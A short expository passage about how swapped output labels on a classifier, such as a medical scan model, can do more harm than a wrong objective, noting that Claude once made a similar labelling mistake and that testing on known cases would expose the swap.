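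A wrong name can also do more damage than a wrong objective. Imagine a network that sorts medical scans into two numbered outputs, "benign" and "malignant", and is right 95% of the time. If a technician installs it with the labels swapped, it will be wrong 95% of the time, and knowing its exact loss function won't help the patients. Claude made the same sort of mistake with the renumbered image classifier when it took trucks for horses, although nobody was relying on the answer. Running a few scans with known diagnoses would expose the swap in minutes, if somebody thinks to do it before a doctor acts on the results.
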